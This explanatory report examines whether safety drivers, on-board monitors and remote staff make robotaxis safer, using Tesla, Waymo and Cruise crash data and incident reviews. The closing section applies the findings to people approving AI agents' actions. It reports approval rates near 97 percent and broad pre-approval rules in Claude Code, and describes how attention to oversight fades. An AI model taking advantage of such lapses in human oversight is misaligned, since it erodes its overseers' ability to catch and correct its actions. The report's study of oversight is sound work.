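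| Redesigned, less attentive backup | 1.5 | 30% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.5 |

If the company redesigns the system and removes the human at the same time, its crash rate falls from 2.5 to 1.5 per million miles. The redesign produces all of that improvement. With an equally good human backup still on board, the new cars would crash 0.8 times per million miles, so removing the human nearly doubles the rate. The company could still truthfully announce that its driverless cars crash 40 percent less than its supervised cars did.

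In the redesigned system, removing the human backup does no harm if the backup has become so inattentive that they prevent no more than a third of crashes. The experiments on vigilance and complacency make a decline from the original 80 percent to that level plausible. At 1.5 crashes per million miles, the automation makes an error that would cause a crash without intervention about once every 670,000 miles. A safety driver who covers 120 miles a shift would face such an error about once every 5,600 shifts, or more than twenty years of full-time work. Smaller errors would give the driver some practice in between, but nobody has measured what share of crashes the driver would still prevent.

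### Why Level 2 cars are a poor comparison for robotaxis

Crash reports from Level 2 cars, which have a human backup, aren't comparable with those from driverless robotaxis, which have none, even though the same federal order covers both. The machines, roads, speeds and drivers all differ, and the different reporting rules alone would prevent a comparison.

Enough property damage alone makes a crash reportable for Levels 3 to 5, but not for Level 2. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the criteria are deliberately stricter for the higher levels because those vehicles do more of the driving. A robotaxi company could therefore have to report a dented bumper that a maker of Level 2 cars would not.

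Robotaxi operators also receive detailed data from their own vehicles, whereas the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear about a crash. When NHTSA first released the data, it said the figures could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-door robotaxi, shows that the files can be misleading even for a single model. The production version has no steering wheel or pedals, but Tesla employees also drive test prototypes that have both. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found four Cybercab crashes in the federal file for automated driving and four in the Level 2 file. The four in the automated file all happened in Austin at 5 mph or less and injured nobody. The four in the Level 2 file happened with a test driver at the wheel. One of those cars was travelling at 53 mph, and two of the crashes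 caused injuries.

Cybercabs probably look more dangerous with test drivers because those drivers were using highways, which the driverless service avoids, and because minor scrapes with a test driver on board never reach the Level 2 file. One of the four crashes in the automated file also had a safety monitor on board, so the file a crash appears in does not reliably indicate whether a human was present.

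Several studies have nevertheless analysed the two kinds of report together. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) used federal records from 2021 to July 2024, keeping 2,380 of 2,703 reports after cleaning the data. They used K-means clustering to sort the reports into four groups of similar records, then looked within each group for conditions that tend to occur together, such as a type of lighting and a type of collision.

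This method can describe the circumstances of crashes, but without mileage data it can't show whether a human backup prevents them. If robotaxi crashes cluster at city junctions and Level 2 crashes on highways, that may simply be where each type of car does most of its driving.

Palit and colleagues' data preparation creates further problems. They removed duplicates by report number, but when two companies report the same crash, their reports have different numbers. Teoh and colleagues found many such repeats. Palit and colleagues also turned categories into numbers before measuring distances. If clear weather becomes 1, cloud 2 and snow 3, the algorithm treats cloud as halfway between clear weather and snow only because of how the categories were numbered.

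Palit and colleagues report that Ding and others (2024) used 1,001 Level 2 and 548 Level 4 crash reports to study how badly people were hurt. If, under the reporting rules, minor crashes enter only the Level 4 data, Level 2 crashes will look more severe on average even if the two systems crash in the same way.

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of cars with driver assistance or automated driving to 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars in similar circumstances. They concluded that automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven cars in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely while turning.

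Matching removes some differences between the crashes, but we still don't know how many miles each group drove in each condition. If robotaxis did five times as large a share of their driving at dusk as other cars did, a larger share of their crashes would happen at dusk even if dusk were no more dangerous for them than for other cars. The comparison was also with ordinary drivers, so it concerns *m* and *h* rather than the value of a human backup.

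### Tesla's robotaxis before and after January 2026

Tesla's robotaxi service comes closer to a direct test because Tesla ran similar cars in the same city with and without an employee on board. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the safety monitor sitting in the front passenger seat, and Electrek reported that the monitor kept a finger on a switch that could stop the car. Tesla began running some cars without a monitor on 22 January 2026.

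Before the change, Tesla reported 14 crashes. Two caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Tesla later revised its report on one of them, a collision with an SUV during a right turn at 2 mph, to say that someone had gone to hospital.

The mileage is an estimate. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026), which reproduces an Electrek article, extrapolated from Tesla's figure of roughly 700,000 paid miles through November to about 800,000 by mid-January. That gives one crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million. Earlier estimates were similar, at one every 62,500 miles in autumn 2025 and one every 55,000 a little later.

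*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing nearly four times as often as human drivers, using Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because that estimate counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (about 5 mph). The robotaxi crashes include two in which the car backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph, and neither would have counted.

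Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September 2026, or about 12 per million. That is 0.69 times the rate with monitors, but a rough 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.36 to 1.3, so the counts don't show whether driverless cars crashed less often than monitored ones.

The crash counts are fairly reliable. Motorhead and AutoGuide both found 43 Tesla reports in the federal file for automated driving, up from 22 in July, and Motorhead classified 19 of the 43 as involving cars with monitors. That is five more than the original 14, because Tesla removed its monitors gradually and many cars still had one after January.

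The monitored mileage is much less certain. Tesla said in July 2026 that customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. That leaves about 2.1 million monitored miles, far more than 800,000. Using this total and all 19 crashes reverses the result.

| Monitored period used | Crashes with monitors | Monitored miles | Monitored crashes per million miles | Driverless rate divided by monitored rate | Rough 95% interval |
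|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 0.8 million (estimate) | 17.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.3 |
| June 2025 to September 2026 | 19 | 2.1 million (to July only) | 9.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.4 |

The larger total probably includes the San Francisco Bay Area, where California requires a person at the wheel. If so, it is too large to compare with the 19 crashes, because Tesla probably reports Bay Area crashes as Level 2 crashes, which the 19 exclude. This would explain why monitored cars seem to have had only 5 more crashes in the 1.3 million miles after mid-January. Better software could also be part of the reason.

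The smaller total covers only paid miles, but Tesla must also report crashes that happen while a robotaxi is driving empty to its next customer. If a third of the driving was empty, the monitored cars covered 1.2 million miles and crashed 11.7 times per million, almost exactly the driverless rate. The evidence therefore can't establish even whether the cars crashed more or less often without monitors.

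### Changes within the driverless period

Tesla's own milestones suggest that its driverless mileage grew faster than its robotaxi crashes, contrary to what Motorhead argued. Motorhead pointed to an increase from 3 driverless crashes a month between May and July to 9 in August and 6 in September. But Tesla had 380,000 driverless miles by late July and a million by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), and it must then have added almost another million during September.

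Dividing the crashes by these miles gives about 24 crashes per million miles up to July, 15 in August and 6 in September. The dates don't match exactly, and late reports could raise the September figure. But the apparent fourfold fall happened entirely among cars without a human monitor. If software, location or reporting can change the crash rate that much in a few months, we can't attribute a modest difference between the periods before and after January to the monitor.

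The kind of crash also matters. AutoGuide found that the median speed in the 43 reports was 1 mph. EVWire (2026) reported that many of the earlier crashes were other drivers' fault, including cars that ran into a stopped Tesla and a bus that clipped its mirror. A monitor in the passenger seat who can only stop the car cannot prevent those. In five reports, three of them since January, a remote employee was driving the car.

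Crashes that no monitor could prevent make any effect of the monitor harder to see. Suppose that monitored cars have 12 reported crashes per million miles, 10 of which would happen with or without a monitor. If removing the monitors tripled the other 2, the total would rise by only a third, to 16. With Tesla's present numbers, an increase of that size could easily be mistaken for chance, even though dangerous errors had become three times as likely to end in a crash.

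A more useful count would cover crashes that the automation caused and a monitor could have stopped. Tesla at first redacted its descriptions of the first 14 crashes, but accounts of at least some of them have since become public, so outsiders could now attempt such a count. The count would still leave out crashes that monitors prevented, and Electrek noted in autumn 2025 that there was no data on how often that had happened.

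### Tesla's claim of no injuries

Tesla published its own safety report on the driverless service in October 2026. According to Tesla Mag (2026), the report covers 3.1 million miles driven without an employee on board from 22 January to 18 October. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions, 4.1 collisions with an airbag deployment and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

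Tesla's injury figure includes only injuries from collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla describes one crash it excluded for this reason, in which a vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and somebody went to hospital. Tesla can reasonably say that its car didn't cause the injury, but "no injuries" does not mean that nobody was hurt in a crash involving a robotaxi.

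A fair comparison would apply the same rule to human drivers, but it is unclear whether Tesla did. Its benchmark of 9.1 expected injury collisions in 3.1 million miles, or about 2.9 per million, looks high. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in the cities where Waymo operated had 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, counting every kind of crash regardless of who struck whom. Adjusting for the third of injury crashes that go unreported would raise that rate to about 2.2.

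At the rate of 1.49, human drivers would have had 4.6 injury crashes over the same distance as Tesla. If they made the first contact in half of those crashes, Tesla's zero should be compared with 2.3, and a fleet no safer than average would have no such crashes about one time in ten. The result is encouraging for Tesla, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison of zero with 9.1 suggests.

The airbag figure is more useful because an airbag either goes off or doesn't. If Tesla's estimate of 4.1 deployments is right, an average fleet would have none only about 2 percent of the time. The pedestrian and cyclist figure is weak evidence, since an average fleet would also have hit nobody more than half the time. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported a vaguer claim Tesla made in July, of "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 driverless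 miles.

All of these figures compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers. Tesla left its monitored miles out of the report, so the report can't show whether the monitors made the service safer. The known injury crashes can't show this either. There were two with monitors, and Motorhead mentions one in the driverless period.

### Waymo's 64 driverless and 25 supervised crashes

Waymo has far more mileage in both supervised and driverless operation. Its data are better than Tesla's for comparing the two because IIHS applied the same standard to Waymo's 64 driverless and 25 supervised crashes. However, IIHS had no mileage for the supervised cars, so it could not calculate their crash rate.

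Whether Waymo's supervised cars crashed less often than its driverless cars depends on how far the supervised cars drove, and that mileage is missing. The driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. At that rate, the supervised cars' 25 crashes would correspond to about 19.5 million miles, so they crashed less often only if they drove further than that.

| Supervised miles, July 2021 to December 2024 (hypothetical) | Supervised crashes per million miles | Compared with the driverless rate of 1.28 |
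|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.5 | 95% higher |
| 19.5 million | 1.28 | The same |
| 40 million | 0.63 | 51% lower |

Because 25 is a small number, chance could explain the difference if the supervised cars drove between about 12 and 31 million miles. Only a total outside that range would show a real difference in crash rates. The monthly mileage reports that Teoh and colleagues want would settle this part of the question at almost no cost to the companies.

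A difference in rates would still not show what the human contributed, because supervised cars do much of the testing of new software and new areas. The automation may well have made more errors in supervised miles.

### Why companies' choices bias the comparison

Companies remove the human where and when they believe the automation already performs well. This selection effect can make human backups look useless or harmful even when they are preventing crashes.

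A hypothetical company operates in a quiet suburb and a busy city centre. Without safety drivers, its cars would crash once per million miles in the suburb and 10 times per million miles in the centre. Safety drivers prevent half of the crashes in both places and cause none. The company removes its safety drivers from the suburb only. Its driverless cars then crash once per million miles, and its supervised cars five times. The driverless cars appear five times as safe, although removing the safety drivers doubled the crash rate in the suburb, from 0.5 to 1.

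Something like this probably happened at Tesla. In an early 2026 earnings call transcribed by Equibles, the company said "rigorous validation" was the limiting factor for expansion. Validating first is responsible engineering, but it means Tesla went driverless early in the places where it had most confidence in the cars. The Standard reported that service outside Austin was often limited to outlying areas.

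Teslarati reported that Tesla had also cut its robotaxi hours by September 2026. The cars stopped at 10 p.m., after running from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. for much of the previous year. They were therefore off the road for some of the late hours when human drivers crash most. Tesla has since extended service in Austin to midnight, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

The Bay Area is a useful exception because the law there requires a person at the wheel, however good the automation is. Tesla said on the same earnings call that it had expanded to Dallas and Houston with the software it used in the Bay Area. Comparing crash rates in the Bay Area with those in Dallas and Houston would be less affected by Tesla's judgement about readiness. The comparison would still have to account for differences between the cities, and Tesla's safety report leaves out the Bay Area.

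Random assignment would remove the bias. A company could choose at random each morning which cars carry a monitor, and keep the software, streets and hours the same for all cars. If a monitor halved Tesla's rate of reported crashes, from 12 to 6 per million miles, Tesla would need about 4 million miles in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It was covering more than a million driverless miles a month by October, so the trial would take well under a year.

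Injuries would take much longer to study. If a safety driver halved Waymo's rate of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, the trial would need about 175 million miles in each condition to detect the difference. The total, 350 million miles, is more than all of Waymo's driverless travel through June 2026. Researchers who want to know whether human backups prevent serious harm therefore need to study both crashes and the errors that safety drivers correct.

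### Simulating what would have happened without the driver

Waymo produced early evidence of this kind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained safety driver at the wheel. The cars also drove 65,000 miles without one.

When a safety driver took over, Waymo's researchers used the car's recordings to simulate what the automation would have done if the driver had not intervened, and checked whether the car would have touched anything. Sometimes other road users had been reacting to the safety driver, so their recorded movements no longer made sense in the simulation. In those cases, the researchers used a model of how people try to avoid a collision.

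"Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data" reports 18 actual contacts and 29 that occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Eight of the 47 involved an actual or expected airbag deployment, and many of the others were minor. Nearly all 47 involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user, so the safety drivers were often compensating for that error as well as for the automation's failure to deal with it.

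If the simulations are right, the cars would have had 47 contacts without a human, and the safety drivers prevented 29 of them. That makes *c* about 62 percent, give or take roughly 14 percentage points for chance. This is the closest thing to a measurement of *c* on public roads. On the Volvo test track, 72 percent of ordinary drivers avoided the obstacle when their car didn't brake, but they faced one staged hazard rather than the real traffic that Waymo's trained drivers handled in Phoenix.

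The Waymo figures also limit how much harm the safety drivers could have done. Even if the drivers had caused all 18 actual contacts by intervening wrongly, which is implausible, the automation alone would have had the 29 simulated contacts, 61 percent more than the supervised cars had. If the drivers caused none of the 18, removing them would have raised the number of contacts from 18 to 47. On this evidence, human backups made Waymo's cars safer in 2019.

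The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to show this. A fleet with 47 contacts per 6.1 million miles would average 0.5 contacts over 65,000 miles, and a fleet with the supervised rate would average 0.2. Zero contacts would be the most likely outcome at either rate.

The estimate depends on Waymo's own simulations. If the simulated road users avoided collisions better than real people would, the researchers undercounted the crashes that safety drivers prevented, and if they avoided them less well, the researchers overcounted. Another weakness is that the estimate treats all contacts alike, when a driver might prevent most scrapes but few severe crashes, or the reverse.

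The result is also specific to the 2019 software. Waymo's automation has improved since then, and the 62 percent may have fallen as its safety drivers had fewer errors to correct. The value of a human backup depends on *mc*, so it could have shrunk a great deal without reaching zero. To find out whether removing the safety drivers made the present fleet safer or more dangerous, Waymo would have to repeat the simulations with interventions from recent supervised driving. It would also have to simulate the crashes that followed an intervention, to check which ones the car would have avoided without the intervention.

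## Remote staff as the remaining human backup

Every American robotaxi operator employs remote staff who respond to requests for guidance from its driverless cars. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car for a short distance. Seven companies answered questions about this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had written to them in February 2026.

### How a request works

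Waymo's letter of 17 February gives the fullest description. Suppose a car reaches a street where cones and a parked lorry leave no obvious way through. The software sends a request, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free agent trained in that type of problem. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The software checks a suggested path against what the sensors detect, then follows it, waits before following it, or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After responding, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

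This takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The connection accounts for little of that time, since the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. After a Waymo hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

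Remote assistance avoids the worst feature of a safety driver's job, which is watching an uneventful road for hours. Remote agents answer one short question after another, so the vigilance decrement should matter much less. But remote assistance can fail if the software doesn't detect that it needs help, if the agent doesn't understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, or if there are too few agents when many cars need help at once, and operators have had failures of all three kinds.

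### The Cruise car that moved without asking

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

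Cruise had remote staff, but the software did not wait for their approval before moving the car. About three minutes later, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. Anyone who relied on it would have thought the car had hit the woman and stopped. The full video arrived early the next morning. This timeline comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the crash for the boards of Cruise and its owner, General Motors, in January 2024.

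The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes for the same review and concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and checked before driving on. This is the best argument for keeping a person on board. A safety driver could have felt the impact, heard bystanders shouting and kept a foot on the brake, without waiting for the software to request help.

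Quinn Emanuel mainly criticised Cruise's managers for how they dealt with regulators afterwards. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone.

A person on board would have helped only if they were paying attention, and Uber's safety driver in Tempe was not. Better software could also have prevented the dragging, and Cruise recalled its cars to make them stay stopped after such a collision. In Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the kerb only after an agent gave it directions. Stopping first gives a remote agent time to help, but only if the software recognises what kind of collision has happened.

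### A wrong answer about a school bus

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that by late January 2026, Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year. NHTSA had opened an investigation the previous October, after a driverless Waymo stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

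Waymos continued to pass stopped school buses after the recall, and at least one did so after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

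Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer, and has not determined a probable cause. It is also investigating a pass on 25 March.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, suggested two possible explanations for the agent's error. The agent may not have held a US driving licence, or may have received an outdated picture over a slow connection. The first is unlikely, because the Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second doesn't explain the error, since the bus had been there long enough for four other vehicles to pass it. The agent may have had a poor view of the signals or looked too briefly, but no published evidence settles this.

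Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argued that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified for advice that the software has little means of checking. If a remote agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse. But the Waymo in Austin asked about the bus's signals because its software could not interpret them confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about whether it had to wait. It would presumably still have braked for a child in its path.

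The agent's answer belongs under *e* in the earlier algebra, the errors that the human backup adds, because the car had already done the right thing. The recall suggests that software caused many of the earlier passes. Correct answers from agents may have prevented other passes that investigators never saw.

### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases it sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

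This time the requests came faster than agents could answer them. In a January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo wrote that its cars wait at such junctions until an agent replies. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. The following sequence comes from the two filings.

| Time | What happened |
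|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Traffic lights begin to fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
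| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

A small increase in requests can produce a long queue. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, they keep up. At 170, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and each new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. These request figures are invented, but they illustrate why 70 people can serve 3,000 cars on a normal day, when the cars need help at different times, and can fail in a power cut, when many need it at once.

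Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the state's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), from the county's transportation authority, both misreport the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on, and people had to retrieve about 60 cars. Waymo says that the total also includes stops in ordinary congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day.

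The backlog does not explain everything. The Waymo at the substation was blocking traffic more than two hours before requests surged, while, according to Waymo, its cars were having no notable trouble with dark signals.

The telephone line for emergency crews failed at the same time. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had the same problem in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. KQED reported that a California law gave operators until July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

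Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the power cut exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo was slow to react, suspending service almost an hour after the surge began. But the rule that made cars wait for confirmation was part of the software, and Waymo has changed it. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and an alert goes off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase.

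If the cars ask for help less often, the queue gets shorter but a human check is lost, so the change is an improvement only if the software is usually right about dark signals. The 7,000 crossings suggest that it is, though agents approved some of them. Companies can also match the number of cars to the staff available. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it could increase staffing to meet demand, but it declined to say how many people it had added.

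More remote agents might not have cleared the streets, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that certain cars may have to move first, which is difficult if agents handle each car separately.

### When a remote employee drives

Remote driving can move a stuck car when remote advice can't. Tesla told Markey in March 2026 that its remote staff may take direct control if every other option has failed. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and its software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo has no remote drivers. Its agents have a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said in February that they had used it only in training.

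Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote employee was driving, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises an Electrek article. The first two became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
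| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

In July 2025, the automation was not moving the car forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote employee accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence. The January crash also began with a monitor's request. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that neither car was carrying passengers. Both cars crashed despite having two human backups, one on board and one remote. The monitors may have assumed the remote drivers had the situation under control, much as drivers on the Volvo test track waited for the car to act, but Tesla has not published what the monitors did.

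Delays matter much more when staff drive a car remotely than when they only give advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres in that time, which is enough to hit a barricade in a tight space. Tesla did not give Markey its delay figures, but says the system checks the connection before accepting commands. No published evidence shows whether delay contributed to any of the five crashes.

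Electrek (2026) notes that the crash rate for Tesla's remote driving can't be calculated because the company doesn't disclose how often it happens. Comparing that rate with the automation's would be unfair anyway, since remote staff take over only when the car is already stuck, often in a narrow gap or beside an obstacle. The speed limit keeps the damage small. But the five crashes show that replacing the automation with a person doesn't guarantee a better manoeuvre.

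However, a ban on remote driving could make the whole service more dangerous even if it prevented some crashes. A San Francisco fire chief told the March hearing that Waymo's remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. If a stalled car makes an ambulance 40 minutes late, that is more serious than a slow scrape against a dumpster.

### How often the cars need help

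Operators reply that the car remains responsible for safety whether or not remote staff answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe if its remote staff never respond, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose the connection.

This reply is convincing for collisions, because an agent who takes several seconds to answer can't be responsible for Waymo's low rate of intersection crashes. The reply is less convincing for traffic and emergency services, because a car that stops safely for its own passengers can still block an ambulance. Crash rates don't include ambulance delays or cases where a car illegally passes a bus.

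Operators also say their cars need little help. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, and that most requests end without advice. But all seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene, and Waymo called its figures a trade secret.

Waymo's staffing gives only a rough idea of how often remote agents help its cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, during which the fleet drives about 4 million miles, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the cars get one about every 6 miles when agents are busy half the time, and about every 57 miles when they are busy a twentieth of the time. Both rates are compatible with what Waymo has disclosed, so its claim could be true, but outsiders can't check it.

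Waymo's software may request help even when it could proceed safely by itself, so a cautious system would ask more often than a reckless one. Markey's office is therefore wrong to treat frequent requests as evidence that the cars are not really autonomous. It would be more informative to know how often agents answer wrongly and what the car does next. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how companies use remote operation. They could start by requiring companies to report agents' error rates. Waymo already logs every interaction between an agent and a car and checks a sample for mistakes.

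## What the driving record says about AI agents that ask for approval

Approving an AI agent's actions is much like the job of Waymo's remote staff, because in both cases the machine stops and waits for a person to answer a question. But many people who use agents let them work and watch for mistakes, which is closer to the job of a Level 2 driver. The driving evidence on these two jobs differs, so Level 2 findings don't automatically apply to people who answer permission requests.

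### Watching, approving and checking afterwards

The same AI agent can put its user in the position of a remote assistant for some tasks and a Level 2 driver for others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three arrangements in Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, which resembles remote assistance. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to supervise it actively in a "watch mode", which resembles Level 2. It also refused some high-risk tasks, much as a robotaxi stays inside its operating domain.

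| What the person does | Closest driving job | Driving findings that carry over | Driving findings that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the agent and interrupts it | Level 2 driver | Attention fades, trust grows, and people wait for the machine to correct itself | Takeover times in seconds |
| Answers permission requests | Remote assistance | People answer wrongly, requests pile up, and the machine may not ask when it should | Lapses during long, uneventful watches |
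| Checks the finished work | None | Few, because nobody can inspect a drive before the car makes it | Most |

Frequent approval requests can still recreate some of the Level 2 driver's problems. Someone who gets a request every minute, nearly all of them harmless, may miss more of the dangerous ones as time passes, as happened with Greenlee's participants.

Several writers have borrowed the driving levels for AI agents. Dan Shapiro's scale for AI-assisted programming, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarised, runs from "spicy autocomplete" to a software factory with nobody in it. It ranks tools mainly by how much of the code the person still writes or reads. A scale by Feng and others, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts, ranks agents by the user's role. At the fourth of its five levels, the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults only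 in specified risky situations. Such an agent is comparable to a robotaxi that calls for remote help, except that a Level 4 car must also reach a safe stop if nobody answers.

People tend to move from approving to watching as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked by default before each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. They also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

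Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That may be true, but the figure, like Fridman's count of Autopilot disengagements, leaves out the times a user should have stepped in and didn't. Users who have switched off approvals also have to interrupt the agent to change anything, so interruptions would rise even if nobody watched more closely. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

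### How often people say yes

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and almost half of command-line users have written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

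An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because careful users with a well-behaved agent could approve that many. If one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent. Comparing that rate with users' responses to plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They evidently will disagree with the agent about questions they care about, although many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger.

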